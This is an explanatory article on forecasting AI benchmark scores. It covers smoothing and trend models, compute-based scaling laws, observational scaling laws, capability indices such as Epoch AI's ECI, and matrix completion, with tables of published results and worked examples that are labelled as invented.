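Forecasters in other fields often avoid committing to a curve for the whole history. They update an estimate of the current level each time a new value y arrives. In simple exponential smoothing, the new level is

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁

and the forecast for every future date is ℓₜ. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latest value. With α = 1 the forecast is just that value, so persistence is a special case of smoothing, as *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* points out.

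Simple smoothing is a poor choice for frontier scores. With α below 1, the level is an average of the current record and earlier, lower ones, so the forecast is below the current record, even though a record can't fall.

A damped trend adds a slope b and lets it fade:

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)φbₜ₋₁

forecast h steps ahead = ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)bₜ

The number β sets how quickly the slope responds to new data, and φ sets how much of the slope carries over to each step, from none at φ = 0 to all of it at φ = 1. Forecasters introduced damping because straight trends in business and economic data often overshot. With Chinchilla's 67.5% as the level, the fitted 1.1 points a month as the slope and 0.9 as φ, the forecast for 15 months later would be 75%, compared with 84% undamped. The damped forecast would never exceed 77.5%.

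Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, compared these methods on a large scale. They ran 19 openly available models on 12 datasets of dated items, such as patents, court cases and medical abstracts, and used each model's scores on older items to predict its score on items from the next year or month. They also tested ARIMA, a family of formulas that predict each value from earlier values and earlier errors, and Chronos-2, a neural network already trained on many other time series. They repeated the monthly test on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding problems, using published results for 28 models. The table gives the average error in points.

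| Method | Next year | Next month | LiveCodeBench, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Simple smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Pooling all past results into one average is the usual way to report a benchmark score, and it predicted worst everywhere. Persistence cut its error by 35% for the next year, by 20% for the next month and by 45% on LiveCodeBench. Chronos-2 cut it by 37% and 38% on the 12 datasets but did slightly worse than persistence on LiveCodeBench. The differences there are small, and with only about 44 problems a month, chance could explain much of an 8.5-point error.

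These results don't carry over directly to frontier scores. Thomas and colleagues tested fixed models on changing items, whereas frontier scores track new models on fixed items. There is no particular reason to expect a fixed model to score higher on newer items. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, for example, did better on more recent news questions but worse on more recent scientific citations. When scores can drift either way, it is sensible to assume no change, and a linear trend is likely to project recent changes too far. For the MMLU record, however, a no-change forecast from July 2022 would have missed the June 2023 score by 19 points.

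### Signs of a bad fit

When there are few points, a quick check is to leave out each record in turn and refit. For MMLU, the straight line gives a forecast of 82.6% with all three records, 78% without Chinchilla, 85% without Gopher, and 98% without GPT-3. Dropping a single result can move the forecast by 16 points, so it needs a wide interval. The logit line with a guessing floor varies less under the same test, with forecasts of 79%, 84% and 90%, which is a reason to prefer it even though its central forecast is almost the same.

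Extrapolation fails in a different way on MATH, because the whole trend comes from one jump. On 30 June 2022, Google's model Minerva raised the record by 43 points. A forecaster working the day before would have had one record and no trend to extend. A day later, the same method gave a pace of 33 points a year. That figure depends partly on how long the old record stood, and the data don't show whether another jump of the same size is coming. When one result accounts for most of the rise, it's worth finding out what produced it and whether it can be repeated, though the forecast is then no longer purely mechanical.

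Near the ceiling, a score's logit depends heavily on where the ceiling is assumed to be. A score of 90% has a logit of 2.2 if the ceiling is 100%, but the rescaled logit is 2.9 if faulty items put the ceiling at 95%, and 4.5 if they put it at 91%. Sampling error is also larger at high scores. On a 500-question test, one standard error on the logit scale is 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.21 at 95%, yet an ordinary least-squares fit gives both results equal weight. A forecaster can give high scores less weight, or stop the fit at about 90% of the ceiling and accept that the last few points depend mostly on which items are faulty.

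## Predicting scores from training compute and across model families

Scores rise over time because developers spend more on training and find better methods, and a trend fitted to dates doesn't separate the two. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, measures the spending more directly. If a developer trains its next model with ten times as much compute as the last one, a forecaster who tracks compute can expect a jump in score that a trend over time would miss.

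For a mixed group of models, training compute predicts scores better than release date. Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of 38 public models with a typical error of 10 points from compute and 15 from release date, though compute's advantage almost disappeared for frontier models alone.

### From compute to loss to score

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss measures how bad those predictions are. More training compute lowers the loss predictably, and models with lower loss usually score higher on benchmarks. Forecasters therefore often predict loss from compute, then benchmark scores from loss.

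The usual formula for the loss comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how long the model trained, because text is never fully predictable. DeepMind estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute, C, is about 6ND FLOP.

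Two models with the same C can have different losses, because one may have too few parameters for its data or too little data for its parameters. Developers often choose a small model and a lot of data on purpose, since small models are cheaper to run. Forecasters therefore replace C with scaled compute, the smallest amount that would reach the same loss with the best balance of N and D. Pimpale and colleagues calculate it like this:

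l = L(N, D) − E

N' = (A(α + β) / (lβ))^(1/α)

D' = (B(α + β) / (lα))^(1/β)

C' = 6N'D'

OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 3.95 trillion tokens, using 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. With DeepMind's constants, its predicted loss above the irreducible minimum, l, is 0.306. A compute-optimal model with the same loss would have 16 billion parameters (N') and train on 1.3 trillion tokens (D'). Its training compute (C') would be 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a quarter less than OLMo 2 7B used.

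The full procedure is:

1. Collect models with known parameter and token counts, and with scores from one test setup.
2. Work out C' for each model.
3. Rescale the scores if the test has a guessing floor, and fit the sigmoid s' = σ(a · log₁₀ C' + b).
4. Estimate the scaled compute of the best model at the deadline.
5. Read the score off the curve and undo the rescaling.

Step 4 is itself a forecast. Suppose that ten times more compute adds 1.5 to the logit of a benchmark score. If a forecaster predicts 50% but underestimates the compute by a factor of three, the actual score will be 67%.

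Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested this kind of fit on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. Across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 points for whole benchmarks such as MMLU. The error grew with longer extrapolations, and curves fitted only to low-scoring models predicted poorly when scores later rose steeply.

If training compute doubles every nine months, as estimated in 2022, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. An error of 6 points would be very good for a forecast that far ahead. But the test used the true compute of the larger models, so the 6 points don't include the error from step 4.

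### Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) made an early mechanical forecast of this kind. Finnveden grouped the GPT-3 paper's results for eight models of different sizes into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which was more than was efficient for the small ones and made them unusually good for their size. A curve fitted to model size would therefore have understated the benefit of making models bigger.

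Finnveden instead fitted the scores to the logarithm of the loss, and used OpenAI's scaling laws of the time to calculate how much compute a lower loss would need. The scores ran from the level expected from guessing to an assumed maximum, usually five points above human performance, and the average weighted every category equally. Finnveden tried straight lines and sigmoids, and thought the sigmoids gave a more sensible central guess, but one more likely to be too low than too high.

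Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least a thousand times more compute, which would cost about $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden thought models would more likely than not reach such scores with 100,000 to a million times more compute. Better software and cheaper hardware might reduce the cost of that larger increase to $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

The first check came from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden found that its average score was on the curves fitted to the GPT-3 models. Its scores for reading and common-sense reasoning were also on trend, while its score on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tasks, was above trend and its scores for question answering and filling in missing words were below. In 2023 Finnveden refitted the curves with PaLM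 included and added GPT-4, which had published scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. One score was above trend, one was on it and two were below, and the average was again on trend.

The prediction for the average stayed accurate as compute rose about 60-fold, by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but the separate categories scattered around it. Some of this success was probably luck. The equal weights were arbitrary, and training methods had improved since 2020, so newer models should have beaten a curve based on older ones. Finnveden thought PaLM looked slightly below trend after accounting for those improvements.

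The scaling laws behind the forecast were also wrong about the best use of compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed that developers could reach the same performance with less compute by training smaller models on more data. Finnveden couldn't just substitute the new formula, because the two projects had measured loss on different text and with different tokens. Combining losses from several developers requires measuring them on the same text, and per byte instead of per token.

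### Observational scaling laws

Some developers train much more capable models than others with the same compute, so a single curve fitted to all their models predicts capability less accurately. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) accounts for this by measuring capability from benchmark scores and letting the relation between compute and capability differ by model family. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in much the same way, such as Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B.

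They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and applied principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component, roughly a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. The table of scores therefore has a low-rank structure, meaning that a few numbers per model and per benchmark are enough to rebuild it closely. (Matrix completion, which fills in missing scores, relies on the same fact.)

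Two equations connect the components to everything else:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

score = h · σ(β · S + α)

S contains the model's components. The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently family f turns compute into capability. The constants α and β depend on the target task but not on the family. The parameter h allows for a limit below 100%, but it was 1 in most of the fits. Within each family, the first component closely followed the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit).

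As a made-up example with one capability component, S, suppose family P has S = 2 log₁₀ C − 44, family Q has S = 2 log₁₀ C − 43, and the task score is σ(1.5S − 1) for both. At 10^22 FLOP, P's model has S = 0 and scores 27%, while Q's has S = 1 and scores 62%, so a single curve against compute can't fit both families. P needs about three times as much compute as Q to reach the same S, but models with the same S have the same predicted score.

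Ruan and colleagues fitted the task equation to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then used it to predict the scores of the other 30. Some of the target tasks, such as unscrambling words, were thought to show "emergence", a sudden rise from near-guessing with no sign of it in small models' scores. With more models plotted, the rise was a steep but smooth sigmoid, and predictions from the components had much smaller errors than predictions from compute. The fitted curves they published in May 2024 also predicted the scores of 20 newer models well, including Llama 3.1 405B, when they checked that September. In an independent test on 38 models, Pimpale and colleagues had a typical error of 7 points using the first component alone, compared with 10 using compute.

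The method also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from models that scored at least 10 points lower. This is limited evidence that it can forecast, because GPT-4 was the only held-out model on one collection. More importantly, the prediction used GPT-4's own scores on MMLU, coding and other ordinary benchmarks, which nobody has before a model exists. Observational scaling laws are good at predicting one test from others. To predict a future model's scores, a forecaster must first estimate the model's components from compute, and the family equation can do that only if the developer keeps its training methods the same.

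### Sharing skills between families

Fitting a separate slope and intercept for every family takes several models from each, and many families have only three to five. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduce the requirement to one. Their model assumes that a few hidden skills determine all the benchmark scores, and that each skill grows with size and data in the same way in every family:

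skill = α_f + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N)(log D)

Only the starting level α_f differs between families, and it captures developer-specific factors such as data quality. Each benchmark score is modeled as a weighted sum of skills, passed through a sigmoid whose lower bound is the score expected from guessing. Because model size and the amount of training data enter separately, the fit can also show which matters more for each skill. Reasoning depended mainly on size, while knowledge depended strongly on both.

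Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks and 30 families. They hid all but the smallest model in a family and predicted the scores of the larger ones, often with smaller errors than fits based on compute alone. The test held back one family at a time rather than all models released after a certain date, so newer families could help predict older ones. A forecaster has no data from future families, and no small model from which to estimate α_f for a family that doesn't exist yet.

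### Small-model ladders and proxy metrics

Developers can predict scores better than outsiders because they can train small models for the purpose. For *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using the same design and data mix as two much larger OLMo 2 models. Training this "ladder" took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models combined. The team used N and D to predict the loss on the correct answers to each benchmark, then used a sigmoid to convert that loss into accuracy. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

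| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% | 11.1 |

Bhagia and colleagues found a partial way to tell, before the big model exists, which predictions will fail. Prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the largest ladder model's loss varied more across the last ten versions saved during its training run (a correlation of 0.82 across ten tasks).

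However, the predicted MMLU score comes from a less common format, in which the models rated each answer's text separately. The usual format lists the options and asks for a letter. Models can't handle that format until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder of small models provides no trend to extrapolate.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict even when the loss is predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* attributes this to the wrong answers, whose probabilities also change as models grow. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 30% to 40% but raise the probability of one wrong answer from 25% to 45%. Its loss on the correct answer improves, but it now gets the question wrong.

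In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for a better intermediate measure than loss. They run a model over an expert-written solution and measure how well it predicts each token, for example by checking whether the token is among its top five guesses. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the steps of a good solution. The researchers use different statistics and weightings to produce 80 such proxy metrics.

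The researchers tested these methods by using early versions of OLMo-3-7B to predict its accuracy after 18 times as much training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday scenes, a sigmoid curve predicting accuracy directly from compute was off by 10.5 points. A curve based on general loss overshot by 9.4 points, and one based on the chosen proxy was off by 0.3. All of these curves had an R² above 0.9 on the early data, so a good fit did not show which would extrapolate well.

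Across ten benchmarks, the average prediction errors were 5.5 points using compute, 5.9 using loss and 2.4 using the proxy. The proxy gave the best prediction on only five of the ten, and on OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points while the prediction from compute was almost exactly right. These results come from a single training run and fairly easy multiple-choice tests. General loss also did poorly in a broader comparison of 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks, where its rank correlation with scores was only 0.36, compared with 0.81 for a combination of proxies.

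### Can anyone predict single tasks?

In May 2022, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* argued that extrapolating scores on individual tasks doesn't work. For each task in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, its author compared the gain from a small model to a 7-billion-parameter model with the gain from that model to DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. The correlation was zero. It was also zero for the subjects within MMLU and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For three sizes of PaLM, earlier gains explained 4% of the variation in later ones.

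Several readers blamed measurement noise. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. The author answered that noise should make the correlation negative, not zero. The middle model's score counts towards both gains, so if it is 5 points too high by luck, the earlier gain looks 5 points too big and the later one 5 points too small.

That is correct, but it also means that a correlation of zero is evidence of some real persistence. In terms of covariance (how far two quantities vary together),

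measured covariance = true covariance − noise variance of the middle score

With a standard error of 5 points, the noise variance is 25, and the measured correlation is zero if true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points across subjects and a correlation of 0.25. The author thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel every time. But with about 60 tasks, chance alone typically moves a correlation by 0.13 in either direction, so they wouldn't need to cancel exactly.

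Others objected to the use of percentages. If two tasks both gain 1.5 on the logit scale at each step, one that starts at 2% gains 6 percentage points and then 19, while one that starts at 73% gains 19 and then 6. Both are perfectly predictable, but the task that gains more points in the first step gains fewer in the second. The author repeated the Gopher analysis with logits and still found no correlation, so the use of percentages can't fully explain the result.

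The most convincing reply is that comparing two steps uses very little of the available information. All sixty tasks were tested on the same three models, so anything unusual about those models could affect every result. A year later, Epoch AI fitted curves to many more models and predicted scores on over half of the individual BIG-bench tasks with less than 10% error, though some predictions were far off. Whole benchmarks were more predictable because errors on separate tasks partly cancelled out.

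Extrapolation is still reasonable for most forecasting questions despite the 2022 result, because they are about a whole benchmark. But the result is a reason to put little weight on how fast scores on a single task improved last time. Benchmarks with few items, such as Cybench (40 tasks), probably behave more like a single task than like MMLU (about 14,000 test questions).

### What compute leaves out

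Developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models, so Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to forecast scores on agent benchmarks. Outside estimates of compute exist, but some rely on weak evidence. Finnveden had to plot Google's PaLM 2 using parameter and token counts from a press leak.

Better training methods are a larger problem. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a tenfold increase in compute takes two and a half years, progress at that rate would make the new model as good as one trained by the old methods with about 13 times as much compute. On the imaginary benchmark where a tenfold increase adds 1.5 to the logit, a 50% forecast that ignores this improvement should be 84%. The correction is very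 uncertain, since the 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, but even a halving time of 22 months would raise the forecast to 65%.

A curve fitted within one family captures none of the progress in methods if the developer used the same methods throughout. In a curve fitted to models from many years, some of the gains from better methods appear as effects of compute, because newer models also tend to be larger. Such a curve's forecasts can still be accurate as long as compute and methods keep improving at the same relative pace.

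These fits also usually count only the compute used for initial training on text, not later stages such as reinforcement learning or test-time compute. One OpenAI model got very different ARC-AGI-3 scores at different levels of reasoning effort, but those scores would all be plotted at the same training compute.

Polo and colleagues partly account for repeated attempts. They predict the chance p of solving each question, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the questions to get the share solved at least once in k attempts. Applying the formula to the average chance instead can overstate that share. If a model solves one question half the time and another 1% of the time, ten attempts solve 55% of them on average, but putting the average chance of 25.5% into the formula gives 95%. Their predictions were accurate for three held-out models on MATH. However, the calculation counts a question as solved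 if any attempt is right, so it overstates the score on a test that accepts only one answer. It also doesn't cover models that use the extra compute to reason for longer.

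## Forecasting through an index of general capability

Observational scaling laws need a model's scores on other benchmarks, which nobody has for a future model. A forecaster can instead use a capability index, which summarizes each model's benchmark results in one number. The best models' index values have risen fairly steadily. The forecaster extends that trend to the deadline, then uses a sigmoid to convert the projected index value into a score on the target benchmark.

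With x for the release date and z for the index, the two steps are

z = cx + d

score = σ(ez + f)

Putting the first equation into the second gives score = σ(ecx + ed + f). This is a sigmoid in the date, the same shape as a direct fit of scores to dates. The index therefore adds no flexibility to the curve, and any improvement has to come from the data used to estimate the index.

The method suits benchmarks with few results because it uses more data than a direct fit. A direct fit uses only the record scores on the target benchmark, of which there may be only two or three. With an index, c and d come from every frontier model that has an index value, including those never run on the target benchmark. The constants e and f come from every model that has been run on it, including weak ones that never held a record.

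### Six routes, tested on past scores

Pimpale and colleagues compared this approach with direct fitting. They tested six methods, each using either the release date or the logarithm of scaled training compute to predict scores directly, through the first principal component of the benchmark scores, or through Elo ratings.

The Elo ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick which of two models' answers they prefer. The rating system, borrowed from chess, turns these choices into a score for each model. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

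The team fitted the straight line to frontier models only, but fitted the sigmoid to all models because they expected equally capable models to get the same score, whether or not they were on the frontier.

The data covered 38 models from 2023 and 2024 and six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (hard tasks from BIG-bench), the hardest level of MATH, GPQA, MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). For the backtest, the team used an expanding window. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each route to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

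The table gives the root mean square errors for frontier models in percentage points. This measure is the square root of the average squared miss, so it gives large misses extra weight.

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the first principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The two methods that predicted an index from date, and then benchmark scores from the index, were the most accurate. Predicting Elo from compute, and then scores from Elo, was by far the least accurate, even though both steps looked sound. For frontier models, the relationship between compute and Elo was nearly linear, with an R² above 0.91, and Elo alone predicted the scores of all models with a typical error of 8 points.

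The samples are too small to rank the routes with confidence. The first fit used only nine or ten models, and its straight line used only the frontier models among them. The average excluded groups without frontier models. The gap between the principal component and Elo could easily be noise, and the 4-point gain over date alone is suggestive at best.

Some of the underlying scores also look wrong. In the paper's data, Qwen2.5-72B scores 1% on the hard MATH problems, while its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, scores 38%. The marking program probably couldn't read the newer model's answers.

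Pimpale and colleagues made their January 2026 forecasts by predicting Elo from date and then benchmark scores from Elo. They used Elo rather than a principal component because nearly all publicly available frontier models have an Elo rating, but many lack some of the benchmark scores needed to compute a principal component. Their forecast for RE-Bench turned out far too low.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

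Testing every model on the same benchmarks becomes impractical over several years. Strong models all score near 100% on old tests, and old models score near 0% on new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive, but only within a narrow range of capability. Questions of varied difficulty cover a wider range with less precision.

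The researchers estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through models that share benchmarks with both. If GPT-4 and o1 both have scores on an old benchmark, and o1 and GPT-5 both have scores on a new one, the researchers can compare GPT-4 with GPT-5.

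The scores determine only relative positions. Adding 1 to every C and every D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. The paper therefore fixes the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, at 0 and its slope at 1.

This fit does not use release dates, but the frontier still rose in a roughly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Extending the line gives about 4.4 by October 2028, roughly three more increases of that size.

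This forecast depends on when the data begin. The main analysis uses results from 2023 onward. Including the sparse results from earlier years lowers the pace to 0.42 units a year and the 2028 forecast to about 3.8.

The researchers also ran a backtest with a cutoff around October 2024, just as reasoning models were arriving. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. The line slightly underestimated the next year's progress, and every model that raised the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model. The researchers chose this cutoff because it was the worst moment for the forecast, so a small miss is encouraging. But this was a single test of the trend in the index, and it didn't check the conversion to benchmark scores.

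Reasoning models may not fully explain the miss. When the researchers allowed the line to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year at that point. The evidence for this bend is fairly weak, because the same procedure also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

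### The Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2026

Epoch AI uses the same equation for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. An earlier version of the index, described in *Interpreting ECI*, had 39 benchmarks and 147 models. The current Bayesian fit gives each model a central value and a 90% interval.

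*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By November 2026, the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard expected of an employee.

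These values allow a rough check of the Rosetta Stone trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the trend's 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year. When GPT-6 Astra came out about 13 months after GPT-5, the trend would have put the frontier at about 164, or between 162 and 167 using the paper's interval for the pace. The actual value was 166, within that range, although Epoch AI changed the benchmarks and the fitting method in between.

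### Converting an index value to a score

Suppose that a new benchmark has results for just two models. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) One model has an index value of 150 and scores 10%, and the other has 162 and scores 28%. Their logits are −2.197 and −0.944. The slope is the gain in the logit per index point:

α = (−0.944 + 2.197) / (162 − 150) = 0.104

The difficulty is the index value at which the logit reaches zero:

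D = 162 + 0.944 / 0.104 = 171

The best model today has an index value of 166, the frontier gains 15 points a year and the deadline is eight months away. The expected index value is 166 + 15 × 8/12 = 176, and the forecast is

σ(0.104 × (176 − 171)) = σ(0.52) = 63%

If these are rescaled scores and the benchmark's ceiling is 90%, the published score should be about 56%.

An error in either step changes the forecast a lot. If the index reaches 171 instead of 176, the forecast falls to 50%, and if it reaches 181, the forecast rises to 74%. The conversion is equally sensitive to error because it is based on only two models. If the stronger model had scored 25% instead of 28%, the forecast would be 55%, and if it had scored 31%, the forecast would be 70%. Chance can easily cause a three-point difference on a 100-question test, where the standard error at that level is 4.5 points. Results from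 more models would make the estimate more stable, even if those models were far from the frontier.

An error in the index changes the forecast more on benchmarks with steeper slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Near the midpoint, an index error of 5 points changes the forecast by about 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. If the frontier advanced 15 index points a year, it would take more than two years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but less than a year on ARC-AGI.

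The sigmoid predicts the score of a typical model with a given index value, but most forecasting questions are about the best score by any model. If three developers have equally capable models, and scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the three will score about 8 points above the curve on average. A forecaster can estimate this correction from how far past records were above the curve.

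### Problems with the index

An Elo rating measures a model against the others in its pool, so a rating of 1300 can mean something different once stronger models have joined. Pimpale and colleagues therefore interpret a future rating as relative to the models that existed when they wrote. Elo also reflects what users like, which may have little to do with the target benchmark. In the paper's data, GPT-4o mini and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have similar ratings, 1274 and 1268, but with the same simple setup GPT-4o mini solved 8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified and Claude solved 27%.

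The ECI's values don't depend on users' votes, but they can shift when Epoch AI adds models or benchmarks and refits the index. A forecaster should therefore take the index values and the benchmark's difficulty and slope from the same version.

Both kinds of benchmark-based index are limited by the tests they include. A principal component stops rising once models have saturated all its benchmarks. The ECI can add harder ones, but it still includes MMLU, HellaSwag and other old tests on which current models score close to the maximum. Those tests help to place older models but provide almost no information about new ones, so a frontier model's ECI score depends mainly on the hardest benchmarks.

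The difficulty of those benchmarks is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the sigmoid is almost flat. Overestimating difficulty makes the forecast too low. In the worked example, a true difficulty of 166 instead of 171 would raise the forecast from 63% to 74%.

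Developers may also train their models to do well on particular tests. To check for this, the researchers compared nine benchmarks on which developers publish results with ten on which they don't. Capabilities estimated from the first set were 0.12 units higher, or between two and three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A single number also can't describe a model that is much better at some tasks than others. In Epoch AI's earlier data, the index values of GPT-4.1 mini and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by about 1 point, but the models scored 45% and 9% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of high-school competition problems. Claude models tend to do better on SWE-bench Verified than the Rosetta Stone equation predicts and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Epoch AI found that a second component, which it named "Claudiness",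 accounts for much of the remaining variation. Models with a high Claudiness value are good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the general index's scale. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. On the invented benchmark, its general index would give a forecast of 37%. Its specialised indices would give 47% if the benchmark tested mathematics and 33% if it tested software engineering.

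A specialised index is the better choice when the target benchmark clearly belongs to one field, though it is based on fewer results. Epoch AI includes a model in such an index only if it has scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that extrapolating the target's own scores may work better if the target depends on skills that no index captures well.

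## Predicting scores on a newly released benchmark

A newly released benchmark has no past scores, so a forecaster has no trend to extend. Its makers usually publish scores for a few current models, and on a hard test most of those scores may be close to zero. But the same models already have results on dozens of older benchmarks, and a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others, so the older results can partly substitute for the missing history.

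The usual technique is matrix completion. The forecaster arranges all known scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and uses the filled cells to predict the empty ones. Film services use much the same method to predict a viewer's rating of a film from other viewers' ratings. The technique works for AI models because tables of benchmark scores have the low-rank structure that Ruan and colleagues found.

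### A small table solved by hand

The rank is how many numbers are assigned to each model and each benchmark. At rank 1, each has one number, and the predicted score is the model's number multiplied by the benchmark's. In this invented table, model C does not yet have a score on the new benchmark.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 45% | 30% |
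| C | 80% | 60% | ? |

If A's number is 1, the three tests' numbers are A's scores of 40, 30 and 20. B scores 1.5 times as much as A on every test, so its number is 1.5. C scores twice as much as A on the two older tests, so its number is 2, and its predicted score on the new test is 2 × 20 = 40%.

Real scores never fit this neatly. Suppose B had scored 36% on the new test. A's result still implies that the test's number is 20, but B's now implies 36 / 1.5 = 24. With u for a model's number and s for its score, the least-squares compromise is

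v = Σus / Σu² = (1 × 20 + 1.5 × 36) / (1² + 1.5²) = 22.8

and C's prediction rises to 46%. B's good result is also slight evidence that B is better than its older scores implied. The next step therefore holds the tests' numbers fixed and refits the models' numbers, which raises B's from 1.50 to 1.51. Repeating the two steps until the numbers settle is called alternating least squares.

This simple version would predict a score of 112% on Test 1 for a model with the number 2.8. Working with logits fixes this. A single number also can't describe a model that is good at coding but poor at mathematics, and a higher rank helps with that.

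### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used their method, BenchPress, to fill in the missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They collected scores from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards, then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8. This left a table in which only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells (23.3%) had a score.

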